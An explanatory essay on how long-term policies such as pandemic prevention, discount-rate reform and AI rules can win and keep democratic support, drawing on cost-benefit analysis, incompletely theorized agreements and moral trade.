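# Building and keeping political and public support for policies aimed at the long-term future

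## What long-term policies ask for, and whose support they need

Long-term policies are laws, institutions and spending programmes whose main benefits arrive decades or centuries after their costs. Examples include carbon taxes, pension reserves, flood defences, vaccine stockpiles and, more recently, rules on advanced artificial intelligence. Each is a policy investment, meaning it imposes costs now for larger social benefits later.

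Long-term policies depend on people alive now to pass them, pay for them and leave them in place, because the future people with the most to gain cannot help. Someone who will be born in 2150 cannot vote, pay tax, or offer a legislator or company anything in return for restraint. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) treat this absence from politics and markets as a reason to suspect that societies have not used some good ways of helping the future.

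Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The weak form treats this as one priority among others, such as relieving poverty today, while the strong form holds that it usually outweighs present concerns. The usual argument for both is that future people matter morally, that there could be a great many of them, and that some actions now would predictably improve their lives or make it more likely that they exist at all. The argument depends heavily on how many future people there could be. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with at least ten billion lives in each century. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion, or more than ten thousand for everyone now alive.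 Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such figures very cautiously, and few voters will ever support a policy because of them. But even weak longtermism implies that institutions should give the far future much more weight than they do now.

A longtermist intervention is a policy, institution or project whose main aim is to improve the distant future. Three examples show how differently such things can cost the living:

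- Pandemic prevention costs money, every year, and in the years when it works there is nothing to see. It also protects the people who pay for it, which most longtermist interventions do less obviously.
- Limits on dangerous technology cost freedom and profit. Schmidt and Barrett discuss an extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: if people could one day build a pandemic pathogen in a garage, preventing it might require surveillance of whole populations.
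- A public body that speaks for future people costs very little money. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose a "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for about two years and give the government non-binding advice. What politicians would give up is some control over the agenda, and the comfort of ignoring the subject without embarrassment.

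### Agreement or imposition

In a cooperative transition, groups with different values agree to move to a safer or better long-term course. The alternative is for one group to gain enough power to impose its own programme. Several writers who care a great deal about the far future prefer agreement, partly for selfish reasons.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of a dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitat. Each camp has an even chance of winning outright, and winning is worth 100 and losing 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about diversity and large animals than about insects, so the welfarists can offer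 to remove 60% of the suffering animals and spare the ones the ecologists prize. If that settlement is worth 60 to each side, both should prefer it to fighting. Tomasik chose the figure of 60 as an illustration, and real disputes may offer smaller gains from compromise, or none.

Another reason is uncertainty about what to aim for. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, points out that most past utopias look dreadful to later generations. It recommends aiming for an intermediate state from which a society could still reach many good futures: very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to coordinate and trade, open options, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. People who disagree about the final goal could all want these things. But I suspect the list appeals partly because it is vague,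 and agreement would get harder once somebody had to say who gives up what. The essay itself presents the list as provisional.

Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold still holds only a ten-millionth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses figures like these to argue that most people would do more good by raising the odds of a future that many groups could endorse than by seeking power for themselves. The argument also assumes that a fair share of people would come to similar moral views if they reflected under good conditions, which the essay treats as far from certain.

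People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism on quite different grounds. Each party does need something to offer, however, and Tomasik states that compromises reflect the power of the parties. People not yet born have no power, so a bargain among the living includes them only to the extent that some living people care about them and have leverage to use on their behalf.

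### The parts of buy-in

A policy has buy-in when it has enough support from the public and decision-makers, or little enough opposition, for a government to adopt it and keep it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) divides the task of getting buy-in into persuading people to reflect carefully before any large and irreversible change, and getting them to act on their conclusions. Ordinary legislation can fail at more stages than these two, so a finer division is useful.

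Mass approval is the support, or at least the tolerance, of voters. Elite approval is support among the ministers, legislators, officials and company heads who decide which proposals are considered. A policy with both can still fail if a veto player objects. A veto player is a person, party or body that must agree before a policy can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a second legislative chamber, while others have a veto only in practice. For example, Arel expects that a country that restrained powerful AI alone might become uncompetitive, which would give less cautious countries power over its choices.

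The policy also has to survive a change of government. John's *Representing future generations* observes that later governments have often repealed institutions of this sort. Approval at one moment is a poor guide to whether an institution will survive. In a 1990 study that John and MacAskill cite, 91% of congressional staff found the reports of the US Office of Technology Assessment "useful" to "very useful", but Congress abolished the office in 1995.

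The three interventions probably face different main obstacles. Pandemic prevention needs new funding every year, so the difficulty is sustaining support. Limits on technology depend on firms and foreign governments that can refuse to comply, whereas an assembly for the future mainly needs politicians willing to create a body that would compete with them for influence.

### Why later benefits count for less

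Even people who accept that future lives matter often give a benefit less weight the later it comes. This is discounting, and the standard formula is

value = benefit / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate per year and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. Suppose that a policy will save 100 lives a century from now. At 1% a year, those lives count today as 100 / 1.01^100, or about 37. At 3% they count as about 5. Put the other way round, at 3% a government would need to save about 19 people in a hundred years' time to match saving one person now. Over four centuries the same rate shrinks 100 lives to less than a thousandth of one.

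People can have four quite different reasons for discounting, and an advocate who answers the wrong one will get nowhere.

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, even if it is certain and its recipients will be no richer. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues compared the views of 197 economists and 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5% among the economists and zero among the philosophers, and zero was the most common answer in both groups. Only about half of the philosophers gave any numbers, so their median is based on few people. The two groups were closer on the overall discount rate, which also accounts for growth and risk. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who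 answered. Because pure time preference is a matter of values, better forecasts will not change it. Advocates can argue against it, or accept it and look for policies that also bring benefits early.

Expected growth is a different kind of reason to discount the future. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra pound will do less for them. This is a good reason to discount money but not lives, since a rich person's death is no smaller a loss. The argument also assumes that the growth happens. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues guessed that climate change could leave growth anywhere between plus 2% and minus 2%, and if people become poorer the argument reverses. The response to someone who discounts for growth is therefore to ask whether the policy is meant for a future in which people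 are richer or poorer, because protection against disaster does the most good when people are worst off.

Uncertainty about a policy's effects calls for evidence. A vaccine plant may turn out to be the wrong kind, or the threat may never come, so it is rational to multiply a benefit by the chance that it arrives. John accepts this but adds that better information would reduce the uncertainty, and so the discount. A 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit leaves a 37% chance of enjoying it after a century, which lowers its expected value about as much as a 1% annual discount rate would. But if the policy is meant to lower that risk, treating the risk as fixed undervalues the policy.

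Voters may also believe in a policy's benefits and care about the people it would help, yet expect a later government to repeal it or divert the money. John and MacAskill trace this distrust to the lack of ways to bind governments to their promises. The effect can be large. If there were an election every four years, and each carried a 10% chance of repeal, a policy would have about a 7% chance of lasting a century, which is equivalent to discounting its benefits at roughly 2.7% a year. Protected funds or laws that are hard to repeal might reassure these voters, but more research on the future would not. Durability therefore matters before a policy passes as well as afterwards, because people who expect a policy to be repealed have little reason to pay for it.

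These four reasons are hard to tell apart from how people vote. Someone who votes against a tax for flood defences may be impatient, expect their grandchildren to be richer, doubt that the defences will work, or distrust the treasury. It takes experiments to find out which reason matters most.

Governments build some of these reasons into cost-benefit analysis, the standard method of comparing a policy's costs with the monetary value of its benefits to present citizens. The British government's discount rate is 3.5%. Freeman and Groom (2026), who also co-wrote the survey of experts, reviewed the rate independently for the Treasury. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks it down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. The formula has no term for distrust of government. Health benefits have a lower rate of 1.5%, because the growth argument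 does not apply to them. The Treasury also lowers the general rate to 3.0% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75. Since 2018 it has limited these calculations to 125 years, which excludes most of the future that concerns longtermists.

The discount rate is itself a political matter. The review followed complaints that the rate "unfairly undermines" schemes with distant benefits, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. Freeman and Groom recommend starting at 3% for ordinary projects and at 1.5% for projects that insure society against disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, with both rates falling over time. Under the existing schedule, £100 of benefit a century away is worth about £5 today. Under the proposed schedules, it would be worth about £8 for an ordinary project and about £34 for pandemic preparedness. People can accept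 this change without becoming longtermists, as long as they agree that help is worth more in a disaster.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether such policies can win support. Philosophical argument can establish whether people with other values have reason to accept a policy, but not whether they will. Bargaining theory identifies deals that would leave every party better off, given assumptions about what each one wants. Surveys record what people say when their answers have no consequences for them. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as distrust of government, but they usually rely on hypothetical choices. Votes, budgets and the histories of particular laws and institutions show what people did when money and power were at stake, but there are few cases and many causes act at once.

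## Which reasons for protecting the future a democracy can accept

A democratic government that spends money on the distant future has to justify the spending to its citizens, most of whom are not longtermists. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the best-known longtermist argument cannot provide this justification, because a government that followed it consistently would lose its voters' support. They also argue that governments don't need it. By their estimates, the danger that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI pose to people alive today is enough to justify spending far more on prevention than the United States does now.

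### The overshoot argument

The argument concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In outline:

1. If future generations never existed, that would be an overwhelming moral loss.
2. An existential catastrophe would therefore be so bad that even a tiny cut in its probability is worth an extreme cost to people alive now.
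3. A government that built its policy on this view would impose such costs.
4. Most citizens care only to a limited degree whether future generations exist, so the government would lose their support.
5. Democratic governments therefore cannot use the longtermist argument to guide their policy on catastrophes.

The second step depends on very large numbers. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, as in the Global Priorities Institute's illustration, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives, and a government that believed this could justify almost any tax.

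Shulman and Thornley think the costs would be extreme in practice too. Such a government might pay scientists large salaries to leave any field that carried even a slight existential risk. It might build sealed underground colonies whose residents would never leave and would train to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It would pay for this by raising consumption taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts.

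They call this policy "democratically unacceptable", by which they mean that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. That is a claim about feasibility. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is the source of several of their risk estimates, complained that the phrase also suggests there is something undemocratic about arguing on behalf of future people. He replied that voters elect representatives partly to act on ideals, and that people admire leaders who were ahead of public opinion, for instance in ending slavery.

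Thornley answered that there is nothing wrong with the advocacy, but that it would be wrong, as well as infeasible, for a government to go far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay. Ord tested this with the example of a rule that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life on average, or $100 million per life. Governments pass inefficient safety rules like this all the time, and it seems hard to call them undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said that a policy has to exceed people's willingness to pay by a large sum as well as a large factor to count as undemocratic. With this condition, the argument still rules out the underground colonies, but it has little force against a cheap policy for the far future that fails a cost-benefit test.

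Ord also denied that concern for the far future has to lead to extreme demands. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up trillions of possible lives. A conservative in the tradition of Edmund Burke might see humanity as a partnership going back 10,000 generations, and not want to belong to the generation that ends it. Someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can still hold that there are limits to what a government may force anyone to sacrifice. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

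Thornley accepted that arguments like these do not overshoot, but objected that they give governments no threshold, because nobody can work out from them how much a billion dollars must reduce risk to be worth spending. The objection is fair, since Burke's partnership offers no guidance on whether to spend $40 billion a year or $400 billion. But Thornley's concession means the overshoot argument applies only to one form of longtermism, the view that governments should add up all possible future lives and act on the total, whatever voters think. Ord doubted that this view has any serious advocates.

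### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley get their threshold from cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take the probabilities from Ord. Over the next century, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is

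0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

That leaves a 17% risk of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American's risk of dying in one in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then estimate the cost of a ten-year prevention package. About $176 billion, a figure based on the Biden administration's budget request for 2023, would go on vaccines, protective equipment and other defences against pandemics. Another $122 billion would pay for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for traces of new pathogens. Nuclear risk and AI safety would get up to $10 billion each. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

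They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together, the group would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million, which is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

In the cautious version of the calculation, the package cuts the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. This saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The milder version uses what the two authors regard as more reasonable assumptions:

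| | Cautious version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

Most of the difference between the two results comes from the assumed cut in risk, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of the estimated risk for the decade, while a cut of 0.5 points removes more than a quarter. To defend the lower figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This restates the assumption more vividly but adds no evidence for it.

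The result also depends on the baseline risk. If the true risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate and the package removes the same share of it, the cautious benefit falls to about $65 billion, far below the cost. The milder one falls to about $800 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Treating the package as a single item is also a problem. Ord pointed out that cost-benefit analysis should judge each part separately, and that some parts might fail even if the average passes. This may be true here, because AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but only about 3% of the cost. If a few billion dollars of AI safety research produced most of the benefit, the package could pass even if the observatory wasn't worth building.

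For pandemics, though, Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument that does not rely on estimates of unprecedented events. One study put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. The margin is thin, but reducing the risk by one fifth is a modest result to expect from that much spending.

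The case is harder to make outside the United States. Britain has a fifth of the population, and by Ord's estimate its government values a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would be worth about one twenty-fifth as much there. That would turn even the 20-to-1 result into a small loss. A smaller country could presumably build a smaller observatory, which weakens the objection a little. Thornley replied that countries could also share the costs, but Ord noted that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a hopeful example. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the United States would have benefited from acting even alone, and that other countries' participation only increased the benefit.

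### Paying for things that mainly help the future

A refuge is a well-stocked shelter in which a small group could survive a global catastrophe and later rebuild. It would save very few of the people alive today, so it fails a cost-benefit test that counts only their lives. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund refuges anyway if citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. They propose adding this "altruistic willingness to pay" to the ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If Americans would give an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

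US agencies and courts have already accepted similar reasoning. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay so that wheelchair users could get in, and noted that pennies each would be enough to justify the rules. A federal appeals court struck down a method of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit.

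The $5 is only an illustration, and surveys and experiments would be needed to find the real figure. Because the threshold includes what people would pay, it changes with public opinion. Longtermists who persuade their fellow citizens therefore raise the amount that a government ought to spend on the far future.

### What the test leaves out

Research on vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics passes the test because it protects the people who pay for it. The sealed colonies fail it because they would cost a great deal and protect almost none of the taxpayers, and few people would donate enough to make up the difference. A ban on a technology with a very small chance of causing extinction would also fail if it delayed medicines and consumer goods that people want.

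Shulman and Thornley claim that giving up such policies would do the future little harm. Many of the best ways to lower existential risk also save lives soon, so they already pass the test. Further measures would achieve less because earlier ones would have removed some of the risk. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping this decade and a 10% chance of destroying civilisation if it does, which makes the overall risk 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point.

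This is plausible, but it may not reassure a strong longtermist. If the expected future population is 100 trillion, forgoing even a hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction loses ten billion lives in expectation, so no remaining gap is small by that standard. The better reason for strong longtermists to accept the test is that they could not get the more ambitious policy anyway and might damage their cause by demanding it.

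The test also changes priorities within a given budget. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Preventing nuclear war therefore ranks very high when judged by lives saved in the near future, and less high when judged by how much it reduces existential risk. A strong longtermist would move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

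Ord's most practical objection was that cost-benefit analysis is weak persuasion. He said it has some influence on civil servants who routinely apply such tests, but bores many voters and repels others, and that appeals to future generations can be more popular. Thornley answered that the paper proposes a criterion for which policies governments should fund, and that advocates may use longtermist arguments to get those policies passed. Ord concluded that he and Thornley did not disagree by much.

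The criterion would still restrict what longtermists ask for. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to not pressing governments for more than the criterion allows. They fear that people will otherwise expect longtermists with power to impose heavy burdens, and will shut them out of politics altogether. The commitment only helps if others believe it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

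Someone who is afraid of dying in a pandemic, a Burkean conservative and a strong longtermist can all vote for the same vaccine programme. Political philosophers have described two ways people with such different outlooks can agree.

John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible moral or religious doctrines each find grounds within their own doctrine for the same principles of justice. They may still disagree about particular cases. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, focused more on people who disagree about principles but can still agree on what to do. In such an incompletely theorized agreement, people support the same policy for different reasons and don't need to settle whose reasons are right. For example, some supporters of endangered species laws believe in duties to nature, others worry about ecological stability, and others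 hope that obscure species will yield medicines.

Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission dealt with their disagreements about punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was too little evidence to work out what those sentences should be. The commission based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

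Settling matters in this way makes a loss less serious. If a court or legislature has not endorsed a grand theory, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and can try again with their convictions intact. But people can agree on a bad result. If past sentences reflected prejudice, the new guidelines would preserve it. Long-term policy faces a similar danger, because people may agree most easily on current practice, which already neglects the future.

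Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, and he does not think their reason for avoiding grand moral theories applies to democratic politics. Such theories helped drive the New Deal, the women's movement and the environmental movement. This favours Ord's position, since campaigners can argue openly for future generations while legislators vote for the same bill for other reasons.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to a split among people who work on AI policy. Some of them worry most about present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about future systems that could threaten whole societies. Stix and Maas recommend setting the argument aside where two conditions hold: nobody is likely to resolve it soon, and both groups urgently need action on some practical problem. They suggest four areas in which this might work:

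- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- limits on the use of AI to manipulate people's behaviour and values

The last of these shows how much the reasons can differ. One group wants to stop companies from exploiting people's data, while the other fears that a future government could use the same methods to make its values permanent.

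Stix and Maas cite earlier technologies as evidence that unity helps. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete aims and persuaded senior American officials, which helped make possible the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. But these few cases were chosen to illustrate the point, and they differed in many other ways. The alliances since formed over actual AI laws are a better test of whether unity helps.

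An incompletely theorized agreement is likely to break down when a new decision depends on the reasons the parties left unsettled. Suppose a coalition wins funding for wastewater monitoring, and the agency must then choose what to look for. Members who joined to prevent ordinary illness will want it to track influenza, while those who joined to prevent extinction will want it to search for engineered pathogens that have never appeared. They will also disagree about when to stop spending, because protecting the living justifies a smaller budget than protecting everyone who might ever live.

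Vague wording can hide such a dispute without resolving it. Sunstein notes that American legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible", which left the real decisions to officials who had no part in the agreement. Stix and Maas see the same risk in statements that developers should build AI responsibly, and would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admit that a quick agreement can cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. They regard such agreements as a stopgap, but policies for the long-term future need to last for decades.

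### Who defines the risks

A coalition can agree on a policy without having had a say in which policies reached the agenda. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small, unrepresentative group has decided which existential risks count and which remedies deserve attention. They call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond present human biology).

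One of their examples is Nick Bostrom's influential early definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. This definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which many people would find very strange.

Cremer and Kemp also point out that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the field receives a great deal of money from billionaires. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. There is less evidence about the general public. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men, but acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist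 ideas. They also grant that an unpopular view can be true.

Cremer and Kemp's argument is stronger on remedies. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the century, yet *The Precipice* recommends research into safe versions of very advanced AI over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp think this choice reflects a prior commitment to advanced technology, or a belief that nobody can stop it. They cite the 1976 convention against weather modification in war as evidence that states can restrain a technology.

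Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do in the name of survival. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. It is hard to tell whether the powers contributed to the deaths, since leaders may use more of them when a disaster is going badly. Cremer and Kemp propose studying the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of what would be lost, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and letting citizens deliberate about which risks to accept.

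Only some of this applies to the cost-benefit approach. Shulman and Thornley count deaths among people alive today, so their calculation does not depend on anyone's vision of a technological future. However, their probabilities come largely from the circle that Cremer and Kemp criticise. Leaving out the AI estimate lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe from 17% to about 8% a century, which is still high. Shulman and Thornley also list slowing down risky technologies among the measures that could be extremely costly, whereas Cremer and Kemp think the field has dismissed bans too quickly. The cost of a ban depends partly on how much people want the technology, which researchers have no special authority to judge.

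### Whether longtermism conflicts with democracy

Of the political values Schmidt and Barrett examine, legitimacy seems to conflict most sharply with longtermism. On common accounts, a government has the right to rule only if citizens consent to it, if it acts through fair democratic procedures, or if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Policies for the far future may fail any of these tests because most citizens do not share longtermist priorities.

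Schmidt and Barrett think the conflict is less clear than it looks. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, so a government may be able to justify preventing it to people who don't care about the far future. Shulman and Thornley rely on the same reason, and it covers the same limited set of policies.

A more ambitious reply is that high stakes can themselves help make a policy legitimate. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that a sufficiently grave emergency, such as climate change, can legitimize measures that would normally be illegitimate. Longtermists could extend this argument to other threats to the future. Schmidt and Barrett expect most theorists to reject the idea that a state can earn the right to rule by doing enough good. Like Cremer and Kemp, they also think a government in a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists in particular, since it might entrench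 bad values or totalitarian rule for a very long time.

Democratic principles can also support giving future people a say. If everyone affected by a decision, or everyone subject to it, should have a say in it, then a vote among the living leaves out most of the people concerned. Both principles face objections. Today's choices influence which people will be born, so it is hard to say that a particular future person is better or worse off because of them. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman adds that present governments do not rule future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. That is less convincing for irreversible harms such as extinction, which repealing a law cannot undo. Even if future people deserve a say, someone alive has to speak for them, and choosing that person raises Cremer and Kemp's objection again.

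Finally, democracy may serve the future better than the alternatives. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. The only systematic comparison that Schmidt and Barrett know of, by the writer Roman Krznaric, found a strong positive correlation between democracy and a measure of solidarity between generations. Most rich countries are liberal democracies, so wealth may explain some of the correlation. And elections reward politicians for focusing on the next few years. Still, the comparison gives longtermists little reason to expect that a government that doesn't answer to voters would take better care of the future.

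## Bargains between people who value the future differently

People can agree that a long-term policy is a good idea and still disagree about whether it is worth paying for now. If the side that cares more about the future has something to offer, it may be able to trade that for the other side's consent.

Suppose a country is considering a reserve fund that would cost each of two groups 10 now and pay each of them 100 in 50 years. The patient group discounts the future at 1% a year, so it values the payout today at

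100 / 1.01^50 ≈ 60.8

The impatient group discounts at 5%, which makes the same payout worth only 8.7 to it. The patient group would gain 50.8 from the fund, but the impatient group would lose 1.3, so it refuses.

The patient group can solve this by paying the impatient group 2 on the day they sign. The impatient group then gains 0.7, and the patient group still gains 48.8. Any payment between 1.3 and 50.8 would leave both better off, so they still have to agree on the amount, and the group that can more easily walk away will probably get the better deal.

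If the impatient group thinks there is only a 50% chance that later governments will keep the promise to pay out, the payout is worth 4.36 to it, and it needs at least 5.64 up front. Impatience alone cost the patient group 1.28, and distrust adds another 4.36. Distrust can therefore cost more than impatience, although here it does so only because impatience has already reduced the payout's value to the impatient group. A patient group with the same doubts would value the payout at 30.4 and join without an upfront payment. If legal safeguards would remove the doubt entirely, the patient group should be willing to spend up to 4.36 on them.

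The patient group could instead pay the whole cost of 20, give the impatient group 10 in cash immediately, and keep both payouts. It would spend 30 on payouts it values at 121.6, and both groups would do much better than under the payment of 2. But the impatient group's children would be among those who go without the money in 50 years, and they have no say in the sale. The deal would also be impossible for something like a sea wall, because it protects whoever lives behind it.

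### Moral trade

The two groups may discount the future differently because they disagree about what they owe to later generations. Their bargain is then a moral trade, which Ord defines as a trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but in return for a small inconvenience, he gets several hundred dollars a year donated to a cause he cares about.

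People with directly opposed views can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out, so they can agree to give to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each sees the two political donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side, so they should switch as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

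Nobody has to accept a deal worse than what would happen without one. Sometimes this seems to rule out every deal. Suppose two people could achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's. If each values working alone at 4, teaming up on their own project at 10, and teaming up on the other's at 3, neither will agree to help. But a coin toss to choose the project is worth 6.5 to each. They could also take turns, or the person whose project they choose could make a side payment, such as a donation to the other's favourite charity. Ord shows that side payments usually work better than lotteries.

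Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, both factual and counterfactual. Factual trust is confidence that the other party will do what they promised. Receipts can help, as can a deposit that anyone who breaks the deal forfeits. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done it anyway, and contracts cannot provide that. The impatient group in the example would join the fund without payment if its discount rate were below about 4.7%. If its true rate is 4%, it can claim a rate of 5% and collect a payment it didn't need. Ord thinks this problem is smallest when a deal lasts a year or so between people who know each other, which suggests it would be more serious in a 50-year bargain between political parties.

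Legislators already make trades of this kind. An independent senator with the deciding vote may support several government bills in return for one policy they care strongly about. Voters have also made trades. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites let Ralph Nader's supporters in closely contested states swap votes with Democrats in safe states. Another site, Repledge, planned to cancel out Republican and Democratic donations in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades happened.

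Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, tested whether people would accept a similar arrangement. In the first of two survey experiments, 2,244 Americans imagined that they and someone else were each about to give $100 to opposing political causes, and that a friend suggested both give to a charity they like instead. When the causes were political parties, 86% agreed, and when they were campaigns for and against abortion rights, 73% did. In the second experiment, Pelc made the offer less attractive. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 2,139 Democrats and Republicans considered giving up their party donations for the sake of public parks, and 83% still agreed, as did 78% of strong partisans.

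The most common worry in the first experiment was that the other person would not keep their side of the deal. About a quarter of participants raised it, while only 4% in the party version and 12% in the abortion version felt they would be betraying their beliefs. Because the experiment involved a single exchange of imaginary donations, the results probably overstate how many people would go through with a real one. They are also weak evidence about bargains between politicians. Participants who had just read a short explanation of vote trading in Congress were less willing to trade themselves, perhaps because they disapproved of politicians doing it.

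Pelc also points out that moral trade depends on finding an issue that matters a lot to one side and little to the other. Such issues become scarcer as people's views on climate, religion and vaccination all line up with their party. A completed trade might build some trust for the next one, but participants who learned that their opponent had agreed were not significantly more tolerant of the other party. In the abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc is more hopeful on this point.

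### When there is much more to share

In the fund example, the impatient group will join only if someone pays it, because the distant payout is worth so little to it today. If the payout were 100,000 instead of 100, the group would value it at about 8,700 today and would join without payment, despite serious doubts about later governments.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) expects advanced AI to increase what people can produce, perhaps a thousandfold, and argues that this would make sharing resources safer than fighting over them. Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with the logarithm of their quantity, so each doubling is worth the same amount.

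Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one country seizes 90% of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other country 200 times as rich as it was, so it has much less reason to fight.

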